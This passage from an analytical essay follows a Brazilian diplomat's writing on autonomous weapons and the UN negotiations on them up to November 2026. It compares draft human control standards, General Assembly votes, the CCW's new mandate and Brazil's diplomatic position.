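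This paper connects the likely targets of autonomous weapons with the negotiations over them. Zaidan and Cunha credit Garcia with observing that the weaker members of a society usually most want limits on force. If poor countries cannot match the military powers' spending, rules are one of the few protections they can seek. But they do not all want the same rules. The students complain that a draft protocol from Argentina, Costa Rica, Sierra Leone and others left much of the work to each state's own procedures.

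### Technology and development in 2025

By 2025 Garcia was working in the science and technology department of Brazil's foreign ministry. *Technology for Whom and for What?* (2025), his article for the journal Global Policy, is about "tech diplomacy", by which he means negotiations among governments, companies and civil society on digital policy and new technology. He wants developing countries to appoint technology ambassadors, train their diplomats and gain access to computing power, perhaps through supercomputers under multilateral control.

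Garcia now says almost nothing about weapons. He mentions the militarization of AI once, in a list of risks that also includes mass unemployment. He also warns that a "Tech Cold War" could make AI more dangerous and damage the global order, and refers to his 2023 essay on the subject, *AI Risk and Global Order*.

Garcia's argument about digital agreements among like-minded countries still matters for the weapons talks. He writes that these agreements are "unlikely to become global frameworks" if they ignore other countries' needs. Powerful states may also reject an agreement they did not help negotiate. Garcia prefers to work through the UN, although he admits there is "a crisis of confidence in international institutions".

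He is thinking mainly of groups of democracies that discuss technology as a contest with authoritarian governments and leave developing countries at the margins. In the weapons talks, many developing countries want binding rules, but some of the strongest military powers do not. If his argument holds there too, it counts against a treaty that only willing states sign, since the United States and Russia could ignore it. But waiting for everyone's consent lets either country block a treaty, and the CCW's 2021 review conference had already failed to agree on negotiations. Garcia does not apply the argument to weapons or say which course he would choose.

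The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines gives some support to both courses. Governments frustrated with the CCW negotiated it elsewhere, and more than 160 states joined, though the United States, Russia and China did not. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave it because they feared Russia.

Recent declarations from the REAIM summits, where governments discuss responsible military uses of AI, look like a more direct test of his argument. The declarations are not legally binding, and support for them is shrinking. According to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, more than 60 countries signed the text at the 2024 summit in Seoul, but only 35 of the 85 countries taking part signed the next one. China endorsed the first summit's declaration in 2023 but abstained in Seoul. It had taken part from the start, so exclusion from the talks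 cannot explain why it stopped signing.

### How far his view changed

Garcia wrote about the Geneva talks in 2019, the likely victims of autonomous weapons in 2021 and development in 2025, but this is weak evidence that he gave up on the talks. In 2019 he already expected poor regions to suffer most, and he returned to the talks in 2022. He wrote the 2025 article for a special issue on tech diplomacy, where a long discussion of drones would have been out of place. He does not say in any of these texts that the stalled talks changed his mind. The changes of subject may owe as much to his jobs, since he worked on peace and security at the UN in 2019, lived in West Africa when he wrote about the targets, and was Brazil's tech diplomat to Silicon Valley by 2022.

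Garcia's position changed most clearly on the safety of soldiers. In 2019 he counted it among the advantages of autonomous weapons. *Killed by algorithms* treats it mainly as a danger, because the weapons protect the soldiers who use them and not the people under attack.

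## What the talks produced between late 2019 and November 2026

For two years after Garcia's essay, governments simply went on deliberating, the least ambitious outcome on his list. The pandemic delayed much of the GGE's work until the second half of 2021. That December, days before the CCW's Review Conference, an American official rejected a treaty and proposed a non-binding code of conduct, another of Garcia's outcomes. Neither a treaty nor a code won consensus. Many states wanted the conference to open treaty negotiations, but Russia, the United States and India were among those opposed. The parties instead gave the GGE ten days of meetings in 2022 (United Nations, 2022) and told it to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures".

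In February 2023 the United States published a political declaration on military AI and autonomy outside the Geneva talks, and more than fifty governments later endorsed it. Garcia had allowed for a declaration by only some states, so this roughly fits his list, although it covers military AI in general and is not binding.

In November 2023 the CCW parties gave the GGE a new mandate to draft "elements of an instrument" by consensus, and left open what kind of instrument it would be (United Nations, 2025). An instrument can be a treaty, a declaration or a code, so the decision ruled out nothing on Garcia's list, but it did require a text. It was the group's first three-year mandate, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, and the parties hoped for a result before the end of 2025, though the group needed all three years.

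### The votes in New York

Garcia had written in Portuguese that other forums might take over the subject if the CCW reached deadlock. The UN General Assembly, which decides by majority, partly did so. In December 2023 it adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. In it, the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, which he summarised in a July 2024 report. The Assembly adopted a second resolution in December 2024 by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions, which led to informal consultations in New York in 2025.

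The later resolutions went further. Brazil co-sponsored the 2025 draft resolution, which called on the CCW parties to finish the elements "with a view to future negotiations". The Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved it by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. On 29 October 2026 the committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, for a text urging the parties to "advance to negotiations" (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The United States, which had voted for the 2023 resolution, voted against this text, as did Belarus, Israel, North Korea and Russia.

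None of these resolutions is binding. The Assembly used them to return the issue to the Geneva talks, putting pressure on the CCW without replacing it.

### The rolling text and its control standard

The GGE's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, proposed a draft in 2024 that delegates called the rolling text, and he kept revising it. The version of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), follows a two-tier approach that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest.

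The first tier covers weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering, or cannot be used lawfully for some other reason. It also covers weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as IHL requires. Most of this is already illegal, so the first tier would mainly have applied existing law to a new kind of weapon. It does not include the ban the ICRC wanted on autonomous weapons that target people.

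The second tier depends on "context-appropriate human judgement and control". States should keep the weapons under a responsible chain of command and make sure that those using them can anticipate and control the effects. They should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. The weapons should not be able to change their mission significantly unless a person intervenes. States should also make sure that someone can deactivate them in time "and/or" that they can destroy or disable themselves.

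The drone in the earlier example, which hunts for rocket launchers in a valley with nobody watching, would probably meet this standard if its designers had tested it well and its commander had confined it to the valley and capped the number of attacks. It would still fail Article 36's test for meaningful human control, because nobody assesses and approves the attack on each launcher. A defender of the drone could argue that the whole search is one attack, which the commander started. That reading makes Article 36's test much weaker, and disputes over what counts as an "individual attack" are one reason governments could use the same phrase to mean different things.

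The two standards also have different purposes. In the draft, judgement and control are needed to ensure compliance with the law, so a state could argue that it needs less of both as its machines get better at complying. Meaningful human control, as many campaigners use the phrase, applies even to a lawful attack, because they object to a machine making the decision. In *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots warned that the growing attention to legal compliance could obscure this wider objection.

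The draft has one advantage over the slogan, which is that an officer can follow an instruction to limit a mission to two hours and ten square kilometres. But Garcia had asked how a commander could abort an attack, and the draft's "and/or" means a weapon could comply without letting the commander do so. A drone with no recall signal, for example, could satisfy that measure by destroying itself when its fuel ran out, long after the commander had changed the order.

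Observers found other gaps in January 2026. Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reports that some wanted people to always keep judgement and control over a weapon's critical functions. Others disliked the word "significantly" because it would let machine learning make small changes to a mission without anyone's approval.

### The text of 4 September 2026

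The group had a day and a half left when in den Bosch circulated a shorter version on 3 September. He had removed a paragraph that, according to Austria, dealt with manufacturing among other things. In the United Nations' transcript of the session, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he explains that some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken duties that states already had. He therefore left the matter to future negotiations. Brazil regretted the cut but called the text "a landing zone" and warned against diluting it further.

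The group adopted its report by consensus the next day, after further changes. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced some "fundamental" changes at the last minute.

The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 gives the fullest account of the adopted wording in *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). The report describes a LAWS as a combination of weapons and technical components that can identify, select and attack a target without an operator's intervention, and that can kill. A weapon is excluded if the person planning or carrying out the attack decides on the specific target and the timing. This description seems to rule out a guided missile fired at a chosen tank and to cover the Harpy, which finds radar targets by itself. France's old position that no such weapon existed would be hard to maintain under this description.

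According to the report, states should operate the weapons under responsible human command and suitably limit the types of target and the scale, duration and area of an operation. They should be able to stop or disable a weapon where feasible. The report keeps the principle that nobody can transfer responsibility for using these weapons to a machine. States should also guard against biased data and people's tendency to trust machines too much.

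The name of the standard had changed. The following week, when the parties met to prepare the Review Conference, the United States and Brazil both referred to "control and human judgment", according to the United Nations' automatic transcript of the meeting, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. In the older phrase, "human" applied to both judgement and control. In the new one, a determined lawyer could argue that it applies only to judgement. But France and Italy still spoke of human control, and Italy added that people could exercise it "directly or indirectly".

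Brazil had a more serious complaint, that the final version no longer mentioned the need for weapons to be reliable and predictable, or for people to be able to trace what a weapon had done. The December 2025 draft had not mentioned these either, and Acheson reports that some observers pointed out the gap in January, although Brazil said that all the earlier versions had included them. Brazil added that the text did not even recognise the existing legal prohibition on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit. Omitting traceability also weakens the part on accountability. If a drone destroys the wrong vehicle and keeps no record of why, investigators can name the responsible commander but may never find out what went wrong.

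Delegations disagreed about whether the two tiers had survived. France said the report confirmed them, and Cuba said they were missing. The ICRC sided more with Cuba, noting in a working paper that the group had failed to agree on the content of prohibitions and restrictions and had confirmed only general principles of IHL.

### The November 2026 conference

States now had to decide what to do with the text. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 to produce a draft protocol that year. They argued that states should settle the remaining disagreements by negotiating rather than repeating the same discussion. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador responsible for this part of the conference, offered a slower version with a 2028 deadline.

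Russia opposed any negotiations. In September it had said that existing law fully applied, that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, and that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war. It accepted the need for human control but wanted each state to choose its own methods.

The United States argued in a working paper of 4 November for a non-binding instrument, which states could revise as technology changed and apply without waiting for ratification. It also said that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. The point about revision has some merit, since amending a treaty is slow. But a government can start following a treaty before ratifying it. And the United States wanted until the end of 2029 to write a first version of its guidelines, which is hard to reconcile with its argument for speed.

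The conference opened on 16 November, and Russia objected to the agenda. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that Russia also kept out observers, including the European Union, so delegates negotiated informally. The parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure. Stanciuc, citing Politico, adds that Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also resisted binding rules, and that France suggested a document with binding and non-binding parts. In the final hours Brazil, Ireland, Belgium and Austria softened their demands because they feared leaving with nothing. Delegates reached the deal at 4:30 on Saturday morning, 21 November.

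| | What the GGE would write | Deadline | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Schialer | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 days a year |
| United States | A non-binding instrument | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Decision | An instrument of undecided legal force | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

The GGE must now "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", according to the decision quoted in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). The instrument must set out how IHL applies to LAWS and how states should put it into practice. By 2028 the group must also recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. The conference formally endorsed the September elements as the starting point.

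Løvold, whose newsletter belongs to the pro-treaty group Lex International, reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". The word may matter less than it seems, because in 2019 the General Assembly, on a proposal from Russia, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and it adopted the treaty in 2024. However, that mandate specified a convention, whereas the 2026 mandate specifies neither a convention nor a protocol as its goal.

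Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement", though she conceded that the glass might be half empty. Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) carried both comments. Nakamitsu can point to real progress, from "possible measures" in 2021 to "elements of an instrument" in 2023 and an instrument in 2026. But the campaigners more accurately described what states committed themselves to. The Secretary-General had asked for a binding treaty by 2026, and any party can still block one in 2028 by withholding its consent.

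On Garcia's list, the outcome falls between continued deliberation and a mandate to "negotiate in earnest". States have agreed to write a text without having to accept that it will be law.

### Brazil's official position

Throughout this period, Brazil wanted more than the talks produced. It had called for a negotiating mandate in 2018, submitted papers on definitions and human control in 2020, and chaired the GGE in 2022 and 2023. In September 2025 it delivered a statement for 42 states that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*.

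Brazil's wording varied between forums. In October 2025, it told the First Committee that force must always be subject to "meaningful human control and oversight". A month later, in a *Working paper* (2025) for the CCW, it praised "context-appropriate human judgement and control" as a concept that was gaining broad support. Brazil may have regarded the second phrase as a practical version of the first. It may also have used the wording that the other governments in Geneva could accept.

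The working paper repeats Brazil's commitment to a legally binding instrument. In September 2026 Brazil specified that this should be a new CCW protocol and said that merely extending the existing discussions would not be acceptable. "Diplomats are very slow," Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said in November, after the country had joined the seven-state proposal.

Garcia's views on control and accountability are close to his government's. Brazil told the First Committee that nobody can delegate accountability for life-and-death decisions to algorithms. Garcia had similarly written that states must not transfer their responsibility to "inanimate beings". But the GGE had agreed on nearly the same principle in 2018, so the resemblance does not show that either influenced the other. Brazil has demanded a treaty for years, whereas Garcia wrote only that the talks might lead to one. Nothing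 shows that he drafted the ministry's papers on weapons.

### Whether to leave the CCW

Brazil has so far preferred to stay in the CCW, but says a treaty "cannot be indefinitely postponed". South Africa, which also wants negotiations, warned in September against moving them elsewhere, because rival forums could deepen the divisions. Singapore argued that a treaty would hardly be effective if the states most able to build and use these weapons did not join.

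The September text is some evidence for this side. Russia, China, India and the United States all accepted a description of LAWS after years of argument about definitions, and they might have ignored one written without them. But the group made a major concession to reach agreement, dropping its language on predictability and traceability.

States that want to leave have two main routes. One is the majority procedure in Article 8 of the CCW, which now needs the agreement of 65 parties. In August 2026, Stop Killer Robots counted 66 that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text, so there may be just enough. However, some of those 66 would probably hesitate to defy the major powers. The treaty also doesn't specify whether the conference could adopt a protocol by vote, so states would first fight over the conference's rules.

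The other route is the General Assembly. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international sales of conventional weapons. Its supporters took the finished text to the Assembly, which adopted it within days by 154 votes to 3. The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it, and Russia neither signed nor ratified it.

A treaty can affect powers that refuse to join it. After the CCW failed to restrict cluster munitions, a group of states banned them in a separate treaty in 2008. The United States stayed out, yet the last American manufacturer stopped making them in 2016. The American government still sent cluster munitions from its stocks to Ukraine in 2023. The effect of such a treaty might be even weaker for autonomous weapons, since a company can sell an ordinary drone and add the autonomy later in a software update.

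The objection that a treaty needs the major powers also applies to a CCW protocol, which binds only the states that accept it. By May 2026, 111 of the CCW's 128 parties had joined the protocol on blinding lasers. Russia and the United States could have let the others negotiate and then declined to join. Their strong opposition suggests they expected even a treaty without them to limit what they could do, perhaps through their allies or suppliers.

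If Russia and the United States hold to their positions, two more years in the CCW will at best produce a non-binding text that both countries may choose to follow. Leaving the CCW could produce stronger rules for fewer states. Governments can partly combine the two courses by helping write the CCW text until 2028 and taking it to the Assembly if someone blocks a protocol. In November the states that wanted a treaty were afraid of going home with nothing, while Russia was not, so a credible plan to go to the Assembly might also improve those states' bargaining position.
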